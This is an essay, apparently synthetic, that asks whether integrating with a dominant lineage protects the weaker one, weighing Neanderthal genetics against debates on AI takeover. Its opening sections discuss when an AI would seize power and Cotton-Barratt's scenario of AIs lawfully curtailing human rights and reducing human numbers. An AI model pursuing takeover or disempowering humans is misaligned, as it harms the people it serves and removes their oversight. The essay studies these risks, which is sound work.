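# Does partial integration with a dominant lineage protect the weaker one?

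## The claim that integration protects, and how to test it

When a strong population meets a weak one, the two seldom stay apart for long. They trade, intermarry, learn each other's languages and sometimes come under one law. Partial integration means lasting ties of this kind between groups that remain distinguishable. Some people who expect AI systems to become more powerful than humans hope that similar ties will keep a place for humans in the world. That hope can be checked against past cases, from the Neanderthals, who interbred with the ancestors of many living people, to the Cherokee Nation, which built its own courts and constitution while the United States expanded around it.

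An exchange from July 2024 shows how easily one such case can be used to support either side of the argument. It took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, under a post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024) asks when it would be rational for an AI system to try to take over the world. It compares the AI's best takeover plan with its best peaceful plan. The result depends on how much the AI values the peaceful outcome, how much more it would gain from ruling, how strongly it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. These factors matter when a takeover has a real chance of failing, but the classic arguments for AI danger, Carlsmith wrote, assume a takeover so easy that most of them hardly matter.

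Matthew Barnett, who has written several posts in favour of legal freedoms for AI systems, replied that takeover is less attractive than many people on the forum suppose, because war wastes resources and gives everyone else, including other AIs, a reason to fight the AI that started it. That AI could instead grow rich legally by selling its labour. Barnett also did not expect all AIs to unite against all humans.

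Erich Grunewald, another commenter, answered that all of this was equally true of the Neanderthals. Violence against them was costly to *Homo sapiens*, peaceful trade might have avoided the risk, and no single human controlled everything. The Neanderthals died out anyway, and Grunewald attributed this largely to *Homo sapiens*, though how large a part our species played is still disputed. He gave this as one of several reasons to doubt that such costs would prevent an AI takeover, and he granted that the analogy is imperfect.

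Barnett then pulled apart two claims:

1. When two populations live side by side, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence.
2. When two populations live side by side, the more intelligent one by default develops goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless the two share values.

Barnett accepted the first claim and disputed the second. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were the less intelligent side was rather weak. He was right to separate the claims, since a single extinction is enough to establish "sometimes", but establishing "by default" requires knowing how such meetings usually go. In the same reply, he suggested in passing that humans, perhaps like the Neanderthals, might have the best chance of lasting if they merged with the other side, in this case the AIs. Neither numbered claim bears on this third idea. The Neanderthals are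 also an odd model for it, since they did partly merge and no Neanderthals are left. Their DNA remains, but whether that counts as survival depends on what one wanted to save.

### Two forms of the claim

Barnett's aside is a version of the augmentation claim, that humans will keep up with AI by coupling their bodies and minds to machines. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, argued in 2017 that people who fail to do so risk becoming "effectively useless, or like a pet", as Forlini reports in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (2026). About 26 people, all with severe disabilities, now use the company's device. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that year, *The Merge*, that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict and a single team need not.

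The other version relies on shared institutions, not changes to the body. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides gain more from continued trade than from destroying each other. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) makes the related argument that an AI with lawful ways to pursue its goals has less reason to deceive people.

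Both versions are about a future in which the balance of power has shifted. For now, humans can still decide what rights AI systems have and which machines to attach to themselves. In the terms used for the historical cases, they are still the dominant lineage. A lineage is any line of descent, biological or cultural, that passes on traits over generations, and the dominant one is the side with more power to impose outcomes at a given time. According to the integration claim, arrangements made now will keep working for humans after they become the weaker side.

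### What might survive

At least four things can survive contact with a dominant lineage, and "protection" may refer to any of them. A *trace* is any of the weaker side's genes, words or practices that persist inside the dominant one. *Group continuity* is the weaker side's survival as a distinct group that reproduces itself. *Influence* is the power to change joint decisions, even when the dominant side objects. *Welfare* is how well the weaker side's members and their descendants live.

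An invented example shows how these outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose a small mountain people supplies the only guides over a pass that a lowland kingdom depends on. To keep the guides working, the king gives their elders a veto over road tolls. At first the mountain people are poor, but they are clearly a distinct people and have some influence. Their grandchildren move to the lowland cities, marry there and do well. A century later nobody speaks the mountain language, the veto is gone, and a tenth of the lowlanders have a mountain ancestor and use mountain words for snow. Trace and welfare have risen, while continuity and influence have fallen to nothing. If the kingdom had instead closed off the villages and paid their inhabitants a pension, the people would continue and might live comfortably, but they would have no say in anything outside their villages.

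Influence is the hardest of the four to observe. A council member who always votes with the majority might have real power and agree with the others, or might have no power at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, warns that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. It adds that people often delegate decisions without losing influence, as long as they can still change the objectives and the rules or take the authority back. The best evidence in any history therefore comes from disagreements, when the weaker side wanted something that the dominant side did not and we can see who got their way.

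Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of the four to care for. Altman wrote that humans can either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and then stops) or find a way to merge with it, and he plainly preferred merging. Musk has since moved the other way. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he now allows that serving as the bootloader could be a success for humanity, though success of that kind would require at most a trace of humanity to remain.

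Merging does not settle the matter either. Émile Torres, a critic of the idea, argues that a human mind copied into software would differ so much from a biological human that it would belong to a new species (Torres, 2026, in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). If so, uploading, the most complete form of augmentation, would end group continuity by design, whether or not it benefited the people who went through it. Torres also doubts that more than a rich few would get the chance. This worry applies to milder forms of augmentation too, since the augmented might keep their influence while humanity at large lost it.

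### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Relative disempowerment* means losing one's share of influence while staying well off, and *absolute disempowerment* means losing the means to meet basic needs. The closed-off villages with their pension suffer only relative disempowerment. If they lost both the pension and the pastures, they would suffer absolute disempowerment as well.

The philosopher Adam Bales draws a similar but finer distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and "incapacitation" for people's loss of the power to build a flourishing life, which includes food and shelter but also meaningful work and friendship. He adds "domination", where one side holds illegitimate power over what the other does. The dominated side may still live comfortably. On one view that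 Bales discusses, domination is present even when the stronger side never uses its power, because the weaker side lives as it likes only with the stronger side's permission.

Some writers are untroubled by relative disempowerment. Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, describes a peaceful version in which humans lose much of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making authority but keep their rights and live alongside AIs. He had already defended such an outcome in the 2024 thread, where he considered silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do. If they lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, he saw no more reason for alarm than if another group of people had done so.

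Owen Cotton-Barratt, arguing with Barnett, agreed that lawful accumulation is fine in itself and thought an AI-driven world might well be desirable. He was alarmed partly by what could happen after a peaceful AI takeover. The AIs might decide that humans used too many physical resources, cut back their rights by legitimate means, then reduce their numbers and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett did not treat this as impossible, but replied that humans have also committed genocide against other humans over arbitrary differences, so similarity between the two sides does not guarantee safety.

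Cotton-Barratt's scenario gives a reason to watch influence most closely, even for someone who cares only about welfare. A comfortable group without influence depends on the goodwill or convenience of others, and has little protection if either ends. It can lose its comfort without violence, or even without anyone intending it. The computer scientist David Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and could see the new industries coming, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. As Duvenaud understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. This is a mild case because most aristocrats stayed very comfortable, but a similar loss would do more harm to a group that started with less.

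### Preserved or delayed

A dominant side usually grants influence because it needs guides, soldiers or taxes, fears a war, or wants an ally against a third party. The test of an arrangement is therefore whether the weaker side keeps its influence after the original reason for granting it disappears. If it does, the influence was *preserved*. If not, its loss was *delayed*.

In the mountain kingdom, the test comes when engineers finish a tunnel under the pass and nobody needs guides any more. If the elders can still block a toll that the king wants, their influence has survived the test. Perhaps the courts have come to treat the veto as settled law, or the mountain families have used their good years to become bankers whom the king dares not offend. Both count as preservation, because the influence no longer rests on its original support. If the king abolishes the veto within the year, the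 elders' influence depended entirely on the pass.

The test can't settle cases where the original conditions still hold, however long the arrangement has lasted. Two centuries of shared power might show that the institutions are strong, or only that the original conditions haven't changed. This limit matters particularly for the institutional claim. Salib and Goldstein's case for peace through trade assumes that humans and AIs will each have something valuable to offer the other. They argue that this may hold for much longer than many people expect, but the test is about what happens once such a condition ends.

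A second, separate question is whether the weaker side was better off for having integrated at all. If I₁(t) is a group's influence at time t after integrating, and I₀(t) is the influence it would have had at the same time by staying apart, then integration protected its influence by the difference, I₁(t) − I₀(t). Suppose the mountain people kept their veto for eighty years and then lost it, which counts as delay. If a neighbouring people on the next pass refused all ties and lost everything to the king's army after twenty years, integration plausibly gave the mountain people sixty more years. But if the neighbours are still independent, integration looks more like a mistake.

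Nobody can observe I₀ for a group that did integrate, so the test depends on comparisons with other groups. The best comparisons are between groups of similar strength that faced the same dominant side at about the same time but integrated to different degrees. Even these can mislead, because dominant sides tend to bargain with groups that are hard to defeat and overrun the rest. An integrated group may therefore have done better because it was strong to begin with. Records are also uneven, since groups that mixed or signed treaties leave descendants and archives, while some that did neither leave hardly anything to study. Finally, integration can itself do harm by spreading disease or drawing away the young, and a count of survivors cannot separate that harm from the harm of contact in general.

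### Reading ancestry in DNA

The oldest cases have no archives, and most of the evidence for mixing is genetic. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries an instruction, usually for building a protein. Genes come in different versions, called alleles, so two people can have the same gene but different alleles of it. Gene flow is the movement of genes from one population into another through interbreeding. Geneticists also use the terms admixture and introgression.

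Neanderthals were a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago. Denisovans were their relatives in Asia. Geneticists first identified them in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in Siberia. Both groups interbred with *Homo sapiens*, the species of everyone now alive. Any comparison between these extinct populations and a people like the Cherokee is only about power and numbers, not about anyone's worth or ability.

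Two small parts of the genome make descent unusually easy to follow. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, and mitochondrial DNA, a short ring of DNA outside the cell's nucleus, passes from a mother to all her children. Each comes from a single line of ancestors, whereas the rest of the genome is a mixture from many. Ten generations back, a man's family tree has 1,024 places; his Y chromosome comes from one and his mitochondrial DNA from another. A population's Y chromosomes and mitochondrial DNA can therefore both disappear while much of its other DNA survives.

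## Dilution by a larger population, and whether it explains the Neanderthals' end

Neanderthal DNA makes up about 2% of the DNA of people whose ancestors lived outside sub-Saharan Africa. Perhaps something else caused the Neanderthals' extinction, and interbreeding preserved a little of their DNA. But interbreeding could itself have caused the extinction. If outsiders kept joining Neanderthal groups and having children there, the groups might slowly have stopped being Neanderthal, without violence or hunger.

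Dilution is a fall in one group's share of a mixed population caused by repeated inflow from the other group. It can happen even if the two groups are equally fit, meaning that their members have the same number of surviving children on average.

### How one-way inflow erases a population

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculated how much inflow of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) it would take for Neanderthals to disappear through dilution. They consider a Neanderthal tribe whose number of breeding adults stays constant. At intervals, a few modern humans join the tribe and replace an equal number of its members. The fraction replaced each time is x, and the calculation tracks a single gene for which the two populations had different alleles.

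1. Before anyone arrives, every allele in the tribe is Neanderthal, so the Neanderthal share is 1.
2. The first newcomers replace a fraction x of the adults. The share falls to 1 − x.
3. The tribe has children for a generation or two. This shuffles the alleles into new pairs, but neither kind has an advantage, so the share stays at 1 − x.
4. The next newcomers replace a fraction x of everybody, including people of mixed descent. What remains is 1 − x of the previous share, or (1 − x)².
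5. After j such cycles, the share is (1 − x)^j.

With x = 0.02, or two newcomers for every hundred breeding adults, about half of the original share is left after 34 cycles and 1% after 228. The share never quite reaches zero, so Amadei and colleagues stop the model when 99% of the tribe carry two modern human alleles of the gene. Since everyone inherits one allele from each parent, that happens when the Neanderthal share q satisfies (1 − q)² = 0.99, or q is about 0.5%. Reaching that point takes 262 cycles at x = 0.02.

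Each cycle must be long enough for one wave to blend in before the next arrives. Amadei and colleagues estimate from data on living hunter-gatherers that an adult stays in the breeding population for about 24 years on average. They want at least two such spans between waves, and they try intervals of 50, 100 and 150 years. The table applies the formula to both ends of their range for x and to the example above.

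| Fraction replaced per cycle (x) | Cycles until half is left | Cycles until 1% is left | Cycles to the end point | Years at 50 per cycle | Years at 150 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 86 | 573 | 659 | 33,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 228 | 262 | 13,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 55 | 64 | 3,200 | 9,600 |

Amadei and colleagues conclude that values of x between 0.008 and 0.08 are enough for near-total substitution within 10,000 to 30,000 years, about as long as they think the two populations were in contact. At 0.008, substitution requires newcomers to arrive about every fifty years for the full 30,000 years.

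The arithmetic is sound. It is an old result in population genetics, called the continent-island model, in which a large continent keeps sending migrants to a small island. Amadei and colleagues also describe how individual people's gene pairs change, and they test how much chance affects the result. Even with only ten tribes of a hundred breeding adults each, chance moves the final figure of 99% only within the range of 98.4% to 99.6%.

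The waves of newcomers in this model are small, but in every case they add up to a little over five times the tribe. A tribe of a hundred breeding adults that takes in two newcomers per cycle has taken in 524 by the end. A lower x spreads the inflow over more time without reducing it much. How plausible such an inflow is depends on how many Neanderthals there were. Amadei and colleagues work with a few thousand. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a modelling study of the same period in Spain and Portugal, gives estimates from 5,000 to 150,000. If the highest are right, dilution would have needed hundreds of thousands of immigrants.

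The result also depends on the assumption that tribe size is constant. If a tribe could grow to make room for newcomers, the Neanderthal share would still fall, but the number of Neanderthal alleles would not. In the model, these alleles disappear because the land is full and each newcomer replaces a resident. The equations don't explain how this replacement happens, and a fuller account might well include competition as part of the explanation.

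Amadei and colleagues deliberately leave out selection and describe their result as a lower bound, reasoning that any selective pressure would only speed up the replacement. That is true of selection against Neanderthal alleles, but selection in favour of an allele would protect it from dilution, as happened with a few Neanderthal alleles.

The Neanderthal share stops falling when the inflow stops. By then, only about 1% of people carry a Neanderthal allele of any given gene. Across ten independent genes, about 10% of people carry at least one, and across a thousand, nearly everyone does. Every member of a population can therefore have some Neanderthal ancestry even when the amount is very small.

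### What changes when mixing goes both ways

In the dilution model, nobody leaves the Neanderthal tribe for the larger population, which is so big that such migration wouldn't change it anyway. *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans* (Neves and Serva, 2012) instead models an exchange in which the same number of people move in each direction every generation and everyone is equally fit.

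Suppose that 5,000 Neanderthals live beside 50,000 modern humans and both numbers stay constant. People who move between the groups carry Neanderthal alleles with them, but the total number of these alleles stays the same on average. The share of Neanderthal alleles therefore falls among the Neanderthals and rises among the modern humans until both reach 5,000 out of 55,000, or about 9%. The rate of exchange affects only how long this takes. If ten people move each way per generation, the gap between the groups shrinks by 0.22% each generation and halves in about 315 generations, or roughly 8,000 years.

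If genes flow only from the larger population into the smaller one for long enough, they replace all of the smaller population's genes, whatever its original size. Mixing in both directions preserves the smaller population's genes, but only in proportion to its numbers, which is about the best outcome mixing can produce for a small population when nothing else favours it.

This result also concerns only the genetic trace. Once the gap has closed, the two groups no longer differ genetically, and everyone in both is 9% Neanderthal. The Neanderthals would then have lost whatever influence they had as a separate party, because no group would be left whose interests could differ from everyone else's.

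The Neanderthals fare even worse as a group in the full version of Neves and Serva's model, which lets the sizes of the two groups drift at random within a fixed total. Eventually one group dies out. Each group's chance of being the survivor equals its initial share of the total population, so the 5,000 Neanderthals would have a 9% chance of outlasting the other group. Interbreeding does not improve those odds, and affects only how much Neanderthal DNA the other group carries by the time the Neanderthals die out.

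The 2% Neanderthal DNA in living people does not show whether mixing was thorough or rare. Thorough two-way mixing would produce that share if modern humans had outnumbered Neanderthals by fifty to one. Very rare mixing would also produce it if the Neanderthals then died out, and Neves and Serva found that the best fit was one person moving in each direction every 77 generations. Selection also removed some Neanderthal DNA after the mixing, which makes the figure harder to interpret. Finding out whether inflow from modern humans diluted the Neanderthals requires evidence from the last Neanderthals themselves.

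### What the last Neanderthals' DNA shows

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. All of them lived less than about 52,500 years ago. The best-preserved, from Goyet cave in Belgium, lived about 45,000 years ago and yielded the fifth high-quality Neanderthal genome. Modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, so some of these Neanderthals could have met them.

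The length of inherited stretches of DNA shows how recently two populations mixed. A child gets long unbroken stretches from each parent, and recombination breaks them up in each later generation. DNA from a great-grandparent from the other population therefore survives in long pieces, while DNA from a distant ancestor survives only in short ones. Geneticists measure the pieces in centimorgans. A piece one centimorgan long has roughly a 1% chance of breaking in each generation.

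Bossoms Mesa and colleagues searched for modern human DNA in ten Neanderthals who lived at most 500 generations after the first likely meetings with modern humans in Europe. If those meetings had brought modern human DNA into the Neanderthals' families, the researchers would have expected several pieces longer than one centimorgan. They found possible modern human pieces in four of the ten, and the longest measured 0.41 centimorgans. Such short pieces could come from much older mixing, 200,000 years ago or more, or from ancestors that both populations shared.

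Researchers have now recovered nuclear DNA, which makes up most of the genome, from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the last 50,000 years. None has recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern humans studied from Eurasia who lived more than 40,000 years ago have Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor four to ten generations back.

The Goyet genome is Neanderthal throughout, apart from the short pieces, which is hard to reconcile with dilution. If the process took 10,000 years and finished 40,000 years ago, the average Neanderthal share in the tribes would already have fallen to about 7% halfway through, when the Goyet individual was alive. If it took 30,000 years, the share at that time would have been nearer 1%.

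Sixteen people is a small sample, and not a random one, since many come from the same region of Europe. If it were random, the result would make it unlikely that more than about one in six late Neanderthals had recent modern human ancestors. Archaeologists have also dated bone tools in Belgium and found no sign that the two populations lived there at the same time, so the Neanderthals there may have had no modern human neighbours. But a model that explains the disappearance of all Neanderthals must also account for those in Belgium.

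### Where the mixed children grew up

Modern humans have Neanderthal ancestors, but late Neanderthals seem to have no recent modern human ancestors. The mixing therefore looks one-sided, and in the opposite direction from what Amadei and colleagues modelled. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer several explanations.

Interbreeding may have changed modern humans more than Neanderthals, at least at first, and one possible reason is timing. If modern humans interbred with Neanderthals early in their expansion, while modern humans were still few, everyone who came later would have descended from the mixed group. The Neanderthals were spread over a much wider area at the time, and any DNA they received would have stayed in the few places where the two groups met. *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* relies on a related principle, that people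 who expand through inhabited country should take up a lot of local DNA, because the few pioneers have children with locals and their descendants then multiply as they move on.

Another possible explanation is that Neanderthals and modern humans differed in numbers or in their choice of mates. Children of mixed couples may also have had different chances of surviving, or may have grown up mainly in modern human groups. In Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse*, Carles Lalueza-Fox, director of the Natural Sciences Museum of Barcelona, who was not involved in the research, favours a social explanation, suggesting that modern humans accepted these children and Neanderthals did not. The article also mentions a possible biological cause, a difference in a gene for red blood cell function that might have led women of mixed descent to miscarry.

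If the children did grow up with modern humans, mixing would have harmed the Neanderthals without diluting them, because each such child was a birth that a Neanderthal group did not get. If a group loses 2% of each generation this way and cannot make up the loss, its size follows the same formula as before, (1 − 0.02)^j, but j now counts generations and the formula gives the fraction of people remaining. About half of the group is gone after 34 generations, less than a thousand years, and those who remain have as much Neanderthal ancestry as before. A group with food to spare could raise more children and recover, but a group already close to the minimum might not.

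No find yet shows where any mixed child grew up, and DNA evidence can't distinguish this explanation from the others. It does fit the evidence of both early modern humans with Neanderthal ancestors and unmixed Neanderthals. If it is correct, personal ties with the stronger side can draw members away from a weaker group while those who remain seem unaffected.

### The defence from uneven mixing

Amadei and colleagues published their model seven months before the Belgian results, but they already knew of a similar problem. A Neanderthal who lived at Vindija in Croatia shortly before Neanderthals disappeared had only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than one who lived in the Altai mountains of Siberia roughly 120,000 years ago. If modern human genes had flowed in steadily, the later Neanderthal should have had more.

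They answer that mixing was uneven. Geography, ecology or culture may have kept some tribes apart from modern humans, and their model leaves out location and describes only the average tribe. On this view, most of the last Neanderthals already had largely modern human DNA, and the skeletons that researchers still recognise as Neanderthal come from rare communities that had stayed isolated.

This argument has some merit. Researchers would classify a person with 7% Neanderthal DNA as a modern human, so a list of Neanderthals will leave out the most diluted tribes. Some late Neanderthals were also extremely isolated. A man from the Mandrin cave in southern France, nicknamed Thorin, belonged to a line that had lived apart from other Neanderthals for tens of thousands of years.

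But a population diluted from 100% Neanderthal ancestry to half a per cent must pass through 70, 50 and 30%, so people with intermediate ancestry ought to turn up somewhere. None of the 16 Neanderthals has such ancestry. The early modern humans with recent Neanderthal ancestors don't fall in that range either, since a single ancestor four generations back contributes only about a sixteenth of a person's DNA.

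The Neanderthals of Belgium and northern France were not an isolated remnant. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found little genetic difference between groups at different sites, and no sign of mating between close relatives in the Goyet genome. These groups also shared ancestors with the Vindija population only about 10,000 years before the Goyet individual lived. If neighbouring tribes had been turning into modern humans for thousands of years, some modern human DNA should have reached these groups through the same connections.

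Estimates of interbreeding are also low. At the best-fitting rate in Neves and Serva's model, only about 70 people would have joined each population from the other over the 130,000 years they allow for. The dilution model requires more than 500 newcomers for a single tribe of a hundred breeding adults. Neves and Serva's estimate assumes equal exchange and uses data from 2010, so it may be well off, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for the dilution model to work.

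Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, reached a compatible result with a different method. In the DNA of 715 ancient hunter-gatherers and early farmers, Neanderthal ancestry rises slightly from southeastern to northwestern Europe. The team's simulations of populations spreading across a map could produce this gradient without selection, when modern humans expanded from the southeast and strong reproductive isolation limited their mixing with Neanderthals along the way.

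The defence therefore leaves dilution as a possible explanation in some places, but not as the general one. Dilution is most plausible where there is the least evidence. Living people's Neanderthal DNA is slightly more similar to the Vindija genome than to the Goyet one, which suggests that most of the mixing happened outside northwestern Europe, and ancient DNA survives poorly in warm climates. Finding a Neanderthal from the Levant, the eastern shore of the Mediterranean, with long stretches of modern human DNA making up a third of the genome would reopen the question for that region.

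### Competition, chance, climate and small numbers

Many researchers attribute the Neanderthals' end to competition. Modern humans may have hunted better, eaten a wider range of food, formed larger networks or had some mental advantage. The best evidence is that after they arrived in Europe, populations grew, tools became more complex and art became more common.

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, object that in much of this work researchers assume, because the Neanderthals lost, that modern humans had an advantage, and then look for it. They also point out that before the replacement, the two populations in the Levant left tools and other remains that archaeologists cannot tell apart. The burst of new culture in Europe might have been a result of the expansion and the encounter rather than the reason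 modern humans prevailed.

Their own model shows how the Neanderthals could have disappeared without being at any disadvantage. It assumes that Europe has room for a fixed number of bands and that Neanderthals and modern humans don't interbreed. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another random band takes over its territory. Occasionally the replacement comes from Africa instead. If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, modern humans are certain to take over eventually, however few there are in Europe at first. This is because more modern humans can arrive from Africa if those in Europe die out, but there are no Neanderthals elsewhere to replace the last European band.

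When bands migrate in both directions, the outcome is no longer certain, but the side from the larger region is still much more likely to prevail. If bands in the two regions are equally likely to migrate, its odds grow roughly with the square of the ratio of populations, so ten times as many bands give odds of nearly a hundred to one. Kolodny and Feldman had to make Neanderthal bands a hundred times more likely to migrate before the two sides had equal chances.

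They also say what would count against their model. Assuming 12,000 years of coexistence, 5,000 people in Europe and bands of 50, chance alone would be too slow to explain the Neanderthals' end if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. They argue that chance can outweigh a small advantage in groups of a few hundred or a few thousand, but they don't believe the two populations were equally fit in every respect.

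Kolodny and Feldman's model, like the dilution model, depends on a larger population that keeps sending migrants. They insist, though, that theirs does not involve swamping. In their model, Neanderthal bands disappear whole, one after another, with their DNA intact, which is much closer to the evidence from the Belgian and French remains. The model has no interbreeding, so it can't account for the Neanderthal DNA in living people, but adding a modest amount of mixing would explain that DNA, and the Neanderthals would still disappear.

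Climate is another possible cause. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, used climate simulations and 123 fossil sites to map where Neanderthals could have lived. Large areas of very suitable land persisted between about 90,000 and 51,000 years ago, and the share of the study area with an estimated chance of more than 80% of being suitable rose from 2.2% to 3.5%. Loss of habitat therefore does not explain why Neanderthals declined or moved south in that period. The study covers only the period up to about 10,000 years before they disappeared.

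Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, give climate a larger role. In their reconstruction, the range suitable for Neanderthals shrank over the long run and was very small around 65,000 years ago, during a harsh glacial period. Mitochondrial DNA from the same era suggests that a group in southwestern France survived the cold and then spread again. Of 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences, 20 belong to one maternal line that began to branch about that time.

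The same data bear on the argument that Neanderthals died out because there were so few of them. The effective population size (the number of breeding individuals that would account for the genetic variety observed) fell steeply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its minimum around 42,000 years ago. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, argue that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and bad luck with births and deaths could have been enough to cause the extinction. Unlike Kolodny and Feldman, they don't need to assume that the two populations competed for the same land. But they do have to explain why a species that had lived in small groups for some 400,000 years died out just after modern humans arrived.

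Inbreeding now looks like the weakest part of that case. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of genetic load, the burden of harmful mutations that builds up in shrinking populations, and found no significant increase. In *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, Day (2026) quotes Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, as saying that the Belgian and French population "does not seem to be dying out". This is stronger evidence against slow genetic decay in that region than against a sudden collapse. A population that crashed within a few thousand years might leave no mark in the genomes of people who lived before the worst of it, and the fall that Fotiadou and colleagues describe began at about the time the Goyet individual died. Their estimate comes from the maternal line alone, so it is less secure than one from whole genomes.

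The evidence fits a combination of these explanations better than any one of them. The Neanderthals were few, their numbers were probably falling near the end, and people from a larger population kept moving into their territory. It is still unclear whether modern humans also had an advantage. Dilution probably contributed little in northwestern Europe, and nobody has yet shown that it contributed more elsewhere.

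Neanderthal groups died out whether they mixed with modern humans or kept apart, although the comparison is rough. If the archaeological date of about 50,000 years for Thorin is right (his DNA suggests a much older one), his people had avoided outsiders for an exceptionally long time before they died out. The well-connected groups of Belgium and northern France died out without any known mixing with modern humans. Other Neanderthals, probably further east or south, did have children with modern humans. They have billions of living descendants, but their groups died out too.

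## What selection keeps after two lineages mix

Roughly 2% of the DNA of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, and it is not a random sample of what the Neanderthals had. Some stretches are common today, while others have disappeared. Selection can explain this difference, because variants that harm their carriers become rarer and variants that help them spread. Dilution alone would lower the share of every Neanderthal gene at the same rate.

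### Why small populations carry more harmful variants

Every child has some new mutations. Most do nothing, but a few very slightly reduce the number of surviving children their carriers have on average. A large population gradually loses these harmful variants, but luck matters more in a small one, where a variant can spread to everybody because a few families who carried it happened to do well. As a rule of thumb, selection can remove a variant only if its disadvantage is larger than one divided by the effective population size.

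Petr, Pääbo and colleagues (2019), in *Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression*, simulated populations with effective sizes of 1,000 for Neanderthals and 10,000 for modern humans. By the rule of thumb, selection would act on disadvantages above 0.1% in the Neanderthals and above 0.01% in the modern humans. A variant that reduced its carriers' number of children by 0.04% would therefore drift in the Neanderthal population but slowly disappear from the modern human one.

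Some Neanderthal groups were small. In *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026) describe a man who lived in Siberia about 110,000 years ago, probably in a group of fewer than 50 people. His parents were related, and he inherited the same DNA from both across 24% of his genome, compared with 1% to 6% in early modern humans. Neanderthals further west seem to have lived in larger groups.

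In *The Strength of Selection against Neanderthal Introgression*, Juric, Aeschbacher and Coop (2016) used the DNA of living people to estimate how harmful Neanderthal variants were. When selection removes a harmful variant, it also removes the harmless DNA beside it, unless recombination has separated the two. As this predicts, Neanderthal ancestry is lowest where genes are dense and recombination is rare. A disadvantage of about 0.04% per harmful variant best fits the pattern in Europeans, and it lies between the two thresholds. Selection this weak is so slow that after 2,000 generations, roughly the time since the mixing, such a variant would still have 44% of its original frequency ((1 − 0.00041)^2000 ≈ 0.44).

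### A fast loss, then almost none

The first children of mixed couples inherited all the harmful Neanderthal variants at once, about 7,000 by Juric and colleagues' estimate. If each variant reduced a person's expected number of surviving children by 0.04%, and these effects multiplied, such a child would be expected to have about 6% as many surviving children as a modern human ((1 − 0.0004)^7000). Juric and colleagues treat this figure as provisional. Harmful variants may not combine in this way, and people compete with their actual neighbours, not with an ideal human without harmful mutations. Neanderthals may also have had other adaptations that compensated.

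Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen independently reached a similar conclusion in *The Genetic Cost of Neanderthal Introgression* (2016). In their simulations, the average Neanderthal had at least 40% lower fitness than the average modern human of the time, according to Discover's *Blame Your Subpar Fitness on That Neanderthal DNA*. This figure is calculated from the assumed effects of mutations, and nobody has observed it in skeletons. It is hard to know what it meant in practice for a population that had survived several ice ages.

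Harris and Nielsen suggest that the Neanderthal share of the mixed population was originally closer to 10%, New Historian reports. Juric and colleagues estimate only 3.4% for the ancestors of Europeans and 3.6% for those of East Asians, but these estimates conflict less than they seem to, because their method detects selection from local dips in Neanderthal ancestry around genes. In the first generations, people with a Neanderthal parent or grandparent carried harmful variants throughout their genomes. When they left fewer children, Neanderthal DNA became rarer across the whole genome, which left no local dips. The 3.4% is therefore closer to the share that remained after the first few generations, and the original share could have been much higher.

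Petr and colleagues simulated this process from a starting Neanderthal share of 10%. Most of the loss occurred within about ten generations. After that, recombination had separated much of the harmless Neanderthal DNA from the harmful variants, and the Neanderthal share hardly changed. Making the Neanderthal population smaller, the modern human population larger or the variants more harmful mainly affected the size of the first drop. None of these changes produced a long decline.

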